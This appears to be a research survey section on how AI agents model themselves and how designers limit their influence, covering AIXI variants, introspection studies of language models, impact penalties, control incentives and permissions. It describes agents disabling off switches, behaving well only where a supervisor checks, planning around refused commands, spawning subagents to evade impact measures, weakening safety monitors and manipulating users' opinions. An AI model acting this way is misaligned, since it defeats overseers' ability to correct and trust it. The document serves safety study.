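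Under joint AIXI, a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose one program predicts every percept correctly but gives each action a probability of ½, while another predicts every action correctly but gives each percept a probability of ½. After ten steps, the evidence would favour the first program by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, under AIXI, because only percepts count. Joint AIXI would multiply the weight of both programs by 2⁻¹⁰, so the evidence would favour neither. A longer program that predicted both actions and percepts would eventually overtake them, so one might expect joint AIXI to learn in the end.

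Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail even in a very simple world, which echoes the agent's last action back as its next percept. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to a run of correct echoes shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, while the probability that AIXI assigns never falls below a fixed positive level.

The proof lets an adversary choose the sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about what those choices will look like. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. The sequence has to be uncomputable, so a real computer in the echo world couldn't produce it by calculation alone. The result is therefore more a problem for the theory than a prediction about coding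 agents.

Normalising the probabilities prevents this failure. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalising divides each probability by their total, so 0.6 and 0.2 would become 0.75 and 0.25. Joint AIXI's predictions then converge on the correct percepts in every deterministic world that keeps producing them, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to worlds that involve chance, but the question is open.

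### Why an agent can't run a full copy of itself

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can contain its own source code, which is usually short compared with everything the program might process. But problems arise when an agent tries to predict its own actions by running that code.

One obstacle to an agent modeling itself is computing time. Suppose an agent tests every program of up to 20 bits as a hypothesis about the world, and runs each for 1,000 steps. There are about 2.1 million such programs, so one round of testing takes about 2.1 billion steps. A hypothesis that simulated the agent step by step would need all of those steps, but it gets only 1,000. Giving each hypothesis more time also makes the agent's own computation longer, so no time limit is long enough for a hypothesis to finish the simulation.

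Even with unlimited time, an agent couldn't always predict its next action, because assuming it could leads to a contradiction. The agent could adopt the rule of doing the opposite of what it predicts, and the prediction would be wrong.

Two agents that model each other run into a similar difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) describes agents that each start with a list of policies the other might follow. Each works out its best response, which may not be on the other's list. Adding it to that list changes the other agent's beliefs, and so may change its best response. The new response may then be missing from the first agent's list. A solution needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that use it.

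### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Reflective oracles provide such a set. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers whether the probability that a given machine outputs 1 is greater than p, even when that machine can consult the oracle itself.

Meulemans and colleagues use the example of a machine to show how a reflective oracle avoids contradiction. The machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, so the answer is false. If the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, and the answer is false again. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold in the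 query, which here is ½. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to game theory, where players avoid similar paradoxes by choosing their moves at random.

An AIXI-like agent with access to a reflective oracle can include itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. No program can act as a reflective oracle, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that one is limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, though it can't compute how close they are. The agent still needs unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such a theory should treat an agent that improves itself.

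Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own behaviour in order to plan less. It has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is following. It evaluates each option for the current step by assuming that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. A chess player could similarly judge each possible move by how well they usually do from the resulting position. Self-AIXI updates its self-model on the better moves it chooses this way, so later comparisons assume better play.

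Catt and colleagues argued that this process eventually matches AIXI's unlimited planning. Their argument needs the self-model to converge on what Self-AIXI does, so Self-AIXI's own policy has to be among the policies it considers. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Catt and colleagues did not prove this for their agent, and show that reflective oracles can fill the gap. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also calls some of the original assumptions unjustified. It proposes a version of Self-AIXI that occasionally acts at random, and proves that it behaves close to optimally in the long run.

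### What an agent gains when others resemble it

Self-AIXI has a self-model but doesn't treat itself as part of the world, because it uses its actions only to learn about its policy and its percepts only to learn about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues replace these two sets of beliefs with one. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", programs that generate both its actions and its percepts. The agent can therefore learn about its surroundings by learning about itself, which is useful if the surroundings contain similar agents.

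Suppose an agent is equally likely to be running program X or program Y, and so is another agent in its world. If there is a 90% chance that both are running the same program, the probability that both run X is 0.45. An agent that treated its own program and the other agent's as independent would calculate ½ × ½ = 0.25. As in Solomonoff induction, the agent's expected loss is at most −log₂ of the probability it initially assigned to the true universe.

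| What is true | Limit on loss if the agent links the two | Limit if it treats them as unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both run X | 1.15 bits | 2 bits |
| One runs X and the other runs Y | 4.32 bits | 2 bits |

These are upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues warn that the actual losses can be the same even when the limits differ. But they prove that linked beliefs predict at least as well on average, if we weight each universe by the agent's own initial probability for it. They also show that a preference for short programs always links an agent to its surroundings to some extent, because describing two similar agents takes less code than describing two unrelated ones.

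Linked beliefs also change what the agent does. The prisoner's dilemma is much like the choice that faced the two robots with the same code. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent believes with probability s that the other player is a copy that will do whatever it does, and otherwise expects the other player to cooperate half the time. If its own choice tells it nothing about which is true, its expected rewards are:

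Cooperate: 2s + (1 − s)(½ × 2 + ½ × 0) = 1 + s

Defect: s + (1 − s)(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) = 2 − s

The agent should cooperate if s is greater than ½. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating with a copy, but its recommendation depends on what would have happened if a fixed program had given a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of that. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent treat its choice as evidence about which universe it is in.

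An agent that treats its choices as evidence can get stuck with a false belief. If it believes that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, it will never depart from that behaviour, and so never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs traps the agent in this way. The agent reasons like someone who carries an umbrella hoping to make it rain, except that it is avoiding bad news instead of seeking good news.

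The framework also improves on AIXI because a universe can contain the computer that chooses the agent's actions. The framework can therefore represent a mushroom, or a malicious command, that changes how the agent chooses. Whether the agent takes such changes into account depends on how it plans. An agent with unlimited planning picks the best policy for all future steps and ignores its self-model, so it assumes it will carry out its plan. An agent that looks one step ahead predicts its later choices from its self-model, so it can consider how an action would change those choices.

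These ideal agents are uncomputable, and so are some of the universes they have to consider. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative to reflective oracles that answers questions about the agent's overall predictions instead of individual machines, but it is uncomputable too. In both versions, agents can predict each other consistently only if they all consult the same oracle. Real systems have no such oracle. Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations will leave the true universe out of their hypotheses, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain.

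### Whether language models can predict their own behaviour

Language models already predict text that includes their own actions, so they could in principle have learned a self-model. Researchers usually ask whether a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a model with such access could help researchers interpret its behaviour in ways that outside tests could not.

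In the standard test, researchers train a model on records of its own behaviour and train a different model on the same records. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second model predicts it, the first may be using something that isn't in the records. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over how to interpret models' advantage in predicting themselves. Other researchers found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and that the self-prediction advantage is no larger than expected given that every model resembles itself most. Similarly, a person can often guess what a friend with similar tastes would order in a restaurant without knowing how either of them chooses. The paper's view is that a model does have privileged access to the concepts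 it has learned, but that the results don't show any awareness of how it processes information.

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how their own and each other's answers would change if the prompt were different. Training greatly improved the models' predictions about themselves, even for prompts from a source that wasn't in the training data. But each model could predict the other as well as the other could predict itself. At least for these two small models, an outsider with the same records could learn as much about a model as the model itself could.

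In another series of experiments, researchers asked models to report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which four models judged the temperature behind their own sentences and those of other models. The sentences were written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, models were no more accurate about themselves than an outside model that saw the same prompt and sentence. The models relied on surface cues, and generally reported a low temperature if the prompt had asked for a "factual" sentence.

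This result is less surprising given that the software running a model usually applies the temperature to probabilities the network has already produced. If the agent is the weights, the temperature is part of its environment, and the network can infer it only from the resulting text. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that the network lacks access to its own internal states.

Grammar judgements are a better test of privileged access, because they concern the model's own probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they gave those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

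Models sometimes describe themselves accurately. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained models to make risky decisions, and the models could then describe this tendency when asked. In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts. The models later reported these amounts accurately, though an outsider couldn't have guessed them from the question. But the models may have stored facts about themselves during training, much as a person might remember being told that they snore.

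### Whether language models can report their internal states

Researchers test for more direct self-knowledge by asking models about their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of experiment that seemed to show that models can report on their activations.

In the first, researchers sort examples into groups according to the model's activations, show the model some examples with their groups, and ask it to place new ones. Singh and colleagues show that the words alone can be enough to do this, so success is not proof of self-knowledge, even though the groups come from inside the model. One study had measured how strongly a model held a fact it had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt said it was Rome, and sorted the results into three groups. Singh and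 colleagues trained simple classifiers that were given only the representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them.

| Model and what the groups measured | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, fact in the prompt | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, fact in the prompt | 42% | 50% |

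The comparison favours the classifiers somewhat, since they could learn from up to 450 examples and the models were given only 30. Even so, it shows that a model could have succeeded without examining its internal states. In a related experiment on descriptions of right and wrong actions, Singh and colleagues formed groups that were unrelated to the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell close to what it would get by always naming the larger group.

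The other kind of experiment changes the model's activations directly. Researchers find the activation pattern for a concept, add it while the model is running, and ask whether the model detects an injected "thought". Anthropic's Claude models sometimes detected one, and rarely reported an injection when there was none. The prompt doesn't reveal whether anything was injected, so a correct report has to depend on something inside the model.

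Singh and colleagues object that the model might notice only that something is odd. They therefore added trials with an odd prompt and no injection. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced the original result, but they also labelled many of these trials as injections. When the models had to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen-3-32B mostly chose neither. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the original result and failed the harder test. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything unusual.

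Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that models lack the ability, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the cases apart. They couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models in the original study, and today's best models are much more capable than the ones they used. They also require more than correct answers, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number was too large could pass the test without representing the model's states in any richer sense. That rule might still be enough for an engineer who wants an alarm.

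The test is also closely related to Critch's boundaries. If the agent is the network and its activations, a strange prompt enters through the passive boundary, as any text does. An injection is infiltration, because it changes the interior without passing through that boundary. Singh and colleagues' harder test therefore measures whether a model can tell a breach of its boundary from a strange prompt.

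Models' explanations of their own answers are unreliable too. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers planted hints in prompts and found that models that used the hints mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. Similarly, participants in psychology experiments from the 1970s confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

### A self-model with the wrong edge

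All these self-models assume a boundary. Baltieri and colleagues start with a fixed set of possible actions and observations, so a modeller has already decided where the agent meets its environment. The universes of Meulemans and colleagues also produce actions and percepts in a fixed format, but each universe must specify which of its events are this agent's actions and percepts. This specification is a bridge hypothesis, and it can be wrong. In tests of self-prediction, the self is one set of weights, while in questions about temperature it also includes the sampling software.

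A self-model can leave out too much. If a coding agent models itself as only its weights and running context, it will expect to forget everything at the end of a session. It may then save a guess in its memory file as a temporary note, without foreseeing that the note will guide its work next week. It might also delete the file to free up disk space, without considering that it would lose what it has learned. A robot that leaves a long tool out of its model of its body could plan a safe path for its arm and hit somebody with the tool.

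A self-model can also include too much. An agent that regards everything in its memory file as its own past conclusions has no reason to check a line someone else added. Treating the file as partly external would protect the agent, but it would then spend time checking notes it wrote itself.

An agent can do worse both by mistaking another agent for a copy of itself and by failing to recognise a real copy. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that wrongly believes it is playing against a copy cooperates and gets 1 on average, when it could have had 2. An agent that doesn't realise it is playing against a copy defects, and also gets 1 when it could have had 2. Several coding agents that run the same model may face a version of this problem when they find the same bug. If each one assumes that another will fix the bug, because it would expect that of an unrelated colleague, none of them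 fixes it.

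## How to state what an AI may influence

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to fix a bug and change nothing else. The agent can't follow this literally, because reading a file changes its running context, running the tests leaves temporary files on the disk, and its final message changes what the user believes. A workable limit has to distinguish the agent's own workings, the things it may change, and the things it must leave alone. The repository is clearly in the second group and the user's private letters are clearly in the third, but the agent's memory file could belong in any of the three.

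Researchers have studied unrequested changes under several names, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). In language-model agents, they have mostly looked for these changes when evaluating a finished system. ToolEmu, for example, replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that risky actions have no real consequences. Someone must decide which influence is unwanted before tests like these can reveal it.

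### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty reduces an agent's reward when it disrupts its surroundings. The designer then doesn't have to list everything the agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state s is from that baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will walk around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few steps, but will still break eggs if its task is to make an omelette.

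The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. One natural baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The vase breaks in that baseline, so an agent that rescues it is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole.

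Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step. An agent that rescues the vase at the first step and leaves it alone scores 50 − 20 = 30. If it puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, it might be penalised for only 3 steps before the vase breaks, and score 50 − 3 = 47. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting, and several of the penalties they tested produced it.

A stepwise baseline solves this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent then loses 1 point once for rescuing the vase, nothing for leaving it alone afterward, and another point for putting it back. It scores 49 if it leaves the vase alone and 48 if it puts it back. Because the vase is still whole when it lands on the belt, the method has to project forward what would happen after the action and after doing nothing to detect the damage.

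| Baseline | Point of comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a belt to stop a diner from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent breaks the vase it has just rescued |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | An agent driving on a winding road can spill coffee in the car without penalty, because doing nothing would have caused a crash |

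A better baseline for the driver would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say such a default is hard to define without referring to a particular task.

The penalty also depends on how d measures a difference. If d records only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging, over all possible states, how much harder the agent has made each one to reach. Another measure, attainable utility, uses a set R of arbitrary goals:

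d = (1/|R|) × Σ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could earn from state s if its goal were r. Suppose the agent could have earned 10 on one goal and 4 on another in the baseline, and can now earn 6 and 5. The penalty is the average size of the two changes, (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, so gains in ability count as well as losses.

Penalizing gains as well as losses can matter for safety. In an experiment with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for both left it alone. But a penalty on gains can also discourage useful improvements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an attainable-utility penalty a smaller role, as one of five parts of an objective for an assistant that accepts correction and shutdown. The penalty is meant to deter irreversible actions that the human has not explicitly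 approved.

All these penalties leave the boundary to the modeller, who specifies the states and actions and picks one action to count as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. For a coding agent, this definition leaves open whether a script the agent started an hour ago should keep running. The script would stop if it counted as part of the agent, but not if it counted as part of the environment.

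The boundary also determines whose abilities the penalty measures. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that an agent can undermine such penalties by creating a subagent. For example, a coding agent might start a second agent with wider access, and a measure limited to the first agent's own tools would miss the increase in power. The measure could also miss a password saved in the memory file if the modeller had left that file out of the state.

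### Control incentives

Instead of discouraging all large changes, a designer can try to ensure that the agent gains nothing by influencing particular things. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a test for this. They consider a single decision D, a variable X and a utility U, and ask whether it would matter if the agent could choose D's effect on X separately from its other effects. X has a control incentive if, for every optimal policy, some decision d satisfies

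E[U if X took the value it would have under d] ≠ E[U]

Both expectations depend on what the agent has observed. A causal graph allows such an incentive only if it contains a path of arrows from D through X to U. Someone can therefore use the graph to rule out an incentive without knowing any probabilities, but not to find out how strong an incentive is.

An agent may still affect a variable in which it has no control incentive. If a coding agent's tests always heat the room slightly, but its score doesn't depend on the temperature, the heat is a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility.

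The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the graph contains the path

posts → opinions → clicks

The system therefore has a reason to change opinions. It might use emotional posts, for example, if emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward, so that reason to change them disappears, but the system still has a reason to recommend posts that the user would like.

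Kenton and colleagues show that this redesign can look harmless in the graph and still go wrong. It depends on how someone trained the user model. Suppose that 40% of users click on the first provocative post they see, but that seeing one changes them, so that 70% click on later ones. Calm posts always get clicks from 50%. If half the views of provocative posts in the past records come from users who had already seen one, a model fitted to those records predicts a click rate of

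0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70% = 55%

The system will recommend provocative posts because 55% is more than 50%. If provocative posts didn't change people, the records would show a rate of 40%, and the system would recommend calm ones. Its policy therefore depends on how users change, even though its reward no longer depends on what happens to the present user's opinions.

The problem is visible in a graph with mechanism variables, where the rule by which posts change opinions affects the rule for predicting clicks, which affects the system's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on users, because the system adapts to how its recommendations affect them.

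Everitt and colleagues anticipated the practical risk. They say the model must predict what the original user would click, and suggest training it on posts offered individually. In the example, this gives a prediction of 40%, so the system recommends calm posts. But the same simple graph describes both the safe and unsafe versions, so the graph alone can't show that the design is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only when the rules other than the agent's decision rules don't respond to changes in one another. Fitting a user model to past clicks violates this condition.

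The example also shows why the causal account's treatment of training matters. If the agent is only the finished recommender, the user model is a fixed part of its environment, but if the agent includes the process that fitted the user model, the agent adapts to earlier users' reactions. An engineer who checks only the finished recommender could miss this adaptation.

### Path-specific objectives

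Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea of removing paths. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate manipulation could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part. If Z is the delicate part, the score of action a is

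U(a, with Z as it would have been under a default action)

In a simple demonstration, an agent has the goal of reaching an ice cream before it melts. There are two paths, and a person is standing on the shorter one, which runs beside a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward of 1 | Reward of 1 |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward of 10 |
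| Push | The person falls in; reward of 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way, and earns 10 in total. When the person's position is the delicate part, the agent evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It can respond to changes in the delicate part but has no reason to cause them.

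Choosing a default raises the baseline problem again. The designer can simulate what would happen under a policy that people trust, use a rule for how the delicate part normally develops, or assume that the delicate part stays as it is. Farquhar and colleagues prefer simulation in principle, but it requires a good enough model of the whole system. They also show that several remedies for reward tampering, including decoupled approval, amount to particular choices of default.

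Removing the incentive provides safety only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this condition to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. They tested their method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when articles were chosen at random.

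Someone also has to choose the graph's variables and decide which are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues say that choosing variables is difficult when it is unclear how to divide reality into them, and that deciding which are delicate is a complicated ethical decision. If a designer treats a user's opinions as delicate but leaves a coding agent's memory file out of the graph, the agent could save notes on which arguments persuade the user and rely on them in later sessions. Without a variable for the file, the designer could not represent that path in the graph or remove it.

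### Agents whose actions people can override

A supervisor can also limit an agent by replacing its actions before they take effect. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what reinforcement learning agents learn when this happens. It adds the function P_A(a | π, s) to the standard model. This function gives the probability that action a actually occurs in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nobody interferes, it equals π(a | s).

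Whether an agent learns to avoid overrides depends on the learning method. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The equation takes the maximum over the next actions a′, which assumes that the agent will be free to take the best one, and it doesn't include P_A. A Q-learner therefore learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode its actions. Evolution strategies search directly for the policy that earns the most reward, so they take overrides into account and may find policies that circumvent them.

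Langlois and Everitt also tested two versions of a method called Sarsa, which judges an action partly by the action that follows it. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action the policy selects, and empirical Sarsa uses the one that actually occurs. They compared all four methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal, unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but this makes many of its later moves random.

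| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No method behaves well in both environments. Ignoring overrides during learning keeps an agent from disabling its off switch, but also keeps it from learning that whisky will impair it.

A designer can get both results by drawing the line between action and environment differently in each world. If the designer of the whisky world records the move the agent chose instead of the move that occurred, the random moves look like a feature of the world, such as a slippery floor, and a Q-learner will avoid the whisky. This works only if the change to the agent's move depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it can't represent a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding whether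 to intervene. In an experiment with such a supervisor, evolution strategies produced a policy that cooperated only where the supervisor was checking.

The same choice arises when a harness refuses a coding agent's command. If the training data records that the agent did nothing, a Q-learner will ignore the refusal. If it records that the agent tried the command and failed, the agent will treat the refusal as part of its environment and have a reason to look for a way around it.

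This blindness to overrides comes from the learning method, so designers can't expect it from every capable agent. When Kenton and colleagues add a variable to the problem for the action that actually occurs, they find that an agent that knows how people override it generally does worse if it ignores this knowledge. A language model that reads "permission denied" in its context can plan around the refusal during the task, whatever its training records contained.

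### Respect for people's boundaries

The limits described so far require someone to specify what the agent should leave alone. Critch's theory of boundaries suggests a more general rule, that AI systems should not break through the boundaries of people and other living systems. Critch wants to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, an online essay that develops this idea, gives the example of a bacterium. We can respect the bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, even if we don't know what it prefers. The essay suggests using infiltration to measure violations.

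The rule is meant to provide only basic safety, which means keeping people alive and in control of whatever is inside their boundaries. It doesn't guarantee that anything good will happen to them. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as Davidad, hopes that preventing boundary violations would secure much of this safety.

A commenter on the essay, whom another commenter identifies as Dalrymple, defines a boundary violation by comparing two models of a person. One allows the world to affect the person only through the usual channels, such as the senses. The other uses the same variables but allows any influence. An action violates the boundary if it makes the restricted model's predictions worse relative to the other model's. Ordinary speech fits the restricted model, but a sound loud enough to cause injury doesn't.

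| Case | Is it a violation? | Dalrymple's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | Speech arrives through the senses |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk out to nearby streets |
| Destroying someone's food sources | Almost surely not | An AI needs a separate goal of providing food |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an impact |
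| Giving someone food they would have bought | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Showing someone an ad that leads to a bad trade | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad works as ordinary ads do |

The table shows that an AI could starve people without crossing their boundaries. Dalrymple accepts this and would add a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere suitable for life. Another commenter suggests extending boundaries to cover property, so that destroying crops would violate the farmer's boundary. Either change would help, but the rule would then depend on more than the boundary around a person's body and mind.

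Another objection is that an AI that wants to hurt someone could create minds the person cares about and make them suffer, without telling the person. The commenter who raises this expects a clever AI to find loopholes that no human would think of, so closing the known ones would offer little protection. The objection doesn't apply to an AI with no wish to do harm, and the commenter agrees that boundaries may be useful in other situations.

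Persuasion is also a problem because it works through the senses. Dalrymple calls it a weak point of the approach and says it needs additional criteria. One of his suggestions is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all, which would rule out a superhuman coding agent that explained its work to its user.

But some boundary crossings are harmless because the person agrees to them. For example, a surgeon cuts through a patient's skin, and a safety rule shouldn't forbid all surgery. A commenter notes that cells let in some viruses much as they let in nutrients. It is hard to explain why only the virus violates the cell's boundary without mentioning what the cell prefers.

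Dalrymple's definition could distinguish nutrients from viruses. Nutrients leave the usual model of a cell accurate, while a virus makes the cell produce more viruses, which that model wouldn't predict. The definition doesn't distinguish surgery with consent from surgery without it, because both change the patient's body in the same way. A designer could add consent as a permitted channel, but would then have to define consent, which brings back some of the questions about preferences that the approach was meant to avoid.

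Another commenter argues that a boundary wide enough to guarantee safety would include a person's entire state, so other people would cross it constantly and the rule would really be about implied consent. Someone replies that this doesn't prove every definition must fail. That is true, but defenders still need to produce one that works.

The rule relies on the Markov blanket account, so it is subject to the same uncertainty about where a person ends. An AI that secretly edits a user's notebook has crossed a boundary if the notebook is part of the user's mind, as Clark and Chalmers say Otto's is, but not if the boundary is the skin.

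A rule that protected all boundaries equally would also protect the AI's own. Engineers would violate it by retraining the model's weights, and a user might violate it by deleting the model's memory file. A designer who wants people to be able to correct the AI therefore has to say whose boundaries the rule protects.

### Permissions in deployed agents

Permissions are a more practical kind of limit, specifying which operations a program may perform on which resources, such as reading or writing a file. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access it needs for its job. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* links this principle to boundaries and suggests using encryption so that only the processes that need a resource have the key to it.

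An engineer can check permissions without measuring impact or working out the agent's goals. But permissions control access, and an agent can cause harm through access it legitimately has. A reasonable set of permissions for the coding agent might leave the following gaps.

| Part | Permission | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Read and write | Add code that another program later runs with wider access |
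| Test script | Read only | Change a file that the script loads |
| Memory file | Read and write | Save a false note that misleads it in later sessions |
| Harness settings | None | Ask someone with access to change them |
| User | Send messages | Persuade the user to approve something harmful |

An agent can get around an access limit without breaking it by making requests to other agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow. Some of these favours are traps that can harm an absent team. With a penalty for harming that team, the share of trap favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting agents' success rate fell by the same amount.

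The researchers also tried automatic feedback on errors that earlier changes had caused. One version listed every file the agents had edited in the last round, and another identified the exact code that had broken the tests. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents do favours more safely without refusing so many. Both the penalty and the feedback require a record of whom each change harms, which ordinary access rules don't provide.

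Confirmation steps are another common safeguard. Farquhar and colleagues point out that making someone type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a repository prevents accidents but doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete it. Requiring a secret password protects against both accidental and deliberate deletion. A coding agent can easily type the confirmation phrase, so the phrase offers little protection once the agent decides that its task includes deletion.

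Permissions written in ordinary language are also open to interpretation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. An agent told to stop unnecessary processes, for example, has to judge whether a monitor is necessary. A developer can remove the ambiguity by stating that the monitor is off limits, and can enforce the limit by running the monitor under an account the agent can't control.

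An agent could also ask when an instruction is unclear, but it may not learn to do so from examples of mistakes alone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that none of its trained models learned to ask for clarification in new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. It cites earlier work in which researchers taught agents to handle vague requests by training them on conversations with clarifying questions.

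Permissions depend on where engineers draw the agent's boundary, usually around a process or a user account. That boundary may be narrower than the system whose influence they want to limit. If the agent includes its tools, it has access to everything they can reach, even if the model's own process can reach very little. If the agent includes its memory file, a permission meant for one session can carry over into later ones. For example, the agent might save the note "the user said to skip the safety check" and follow it a week later.

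Training data can extend an agent's influence further. Suppose a coding agent has no access to its weights, but its developers use records of its work to train the next version. Whatever it writes in those records can affect the new weights. If the agent is defined as the current process, it has stayed within its permissions, but if the definition includes the training process and the resulting versions, the agent has helped to change itself through a file it was allowed to write.
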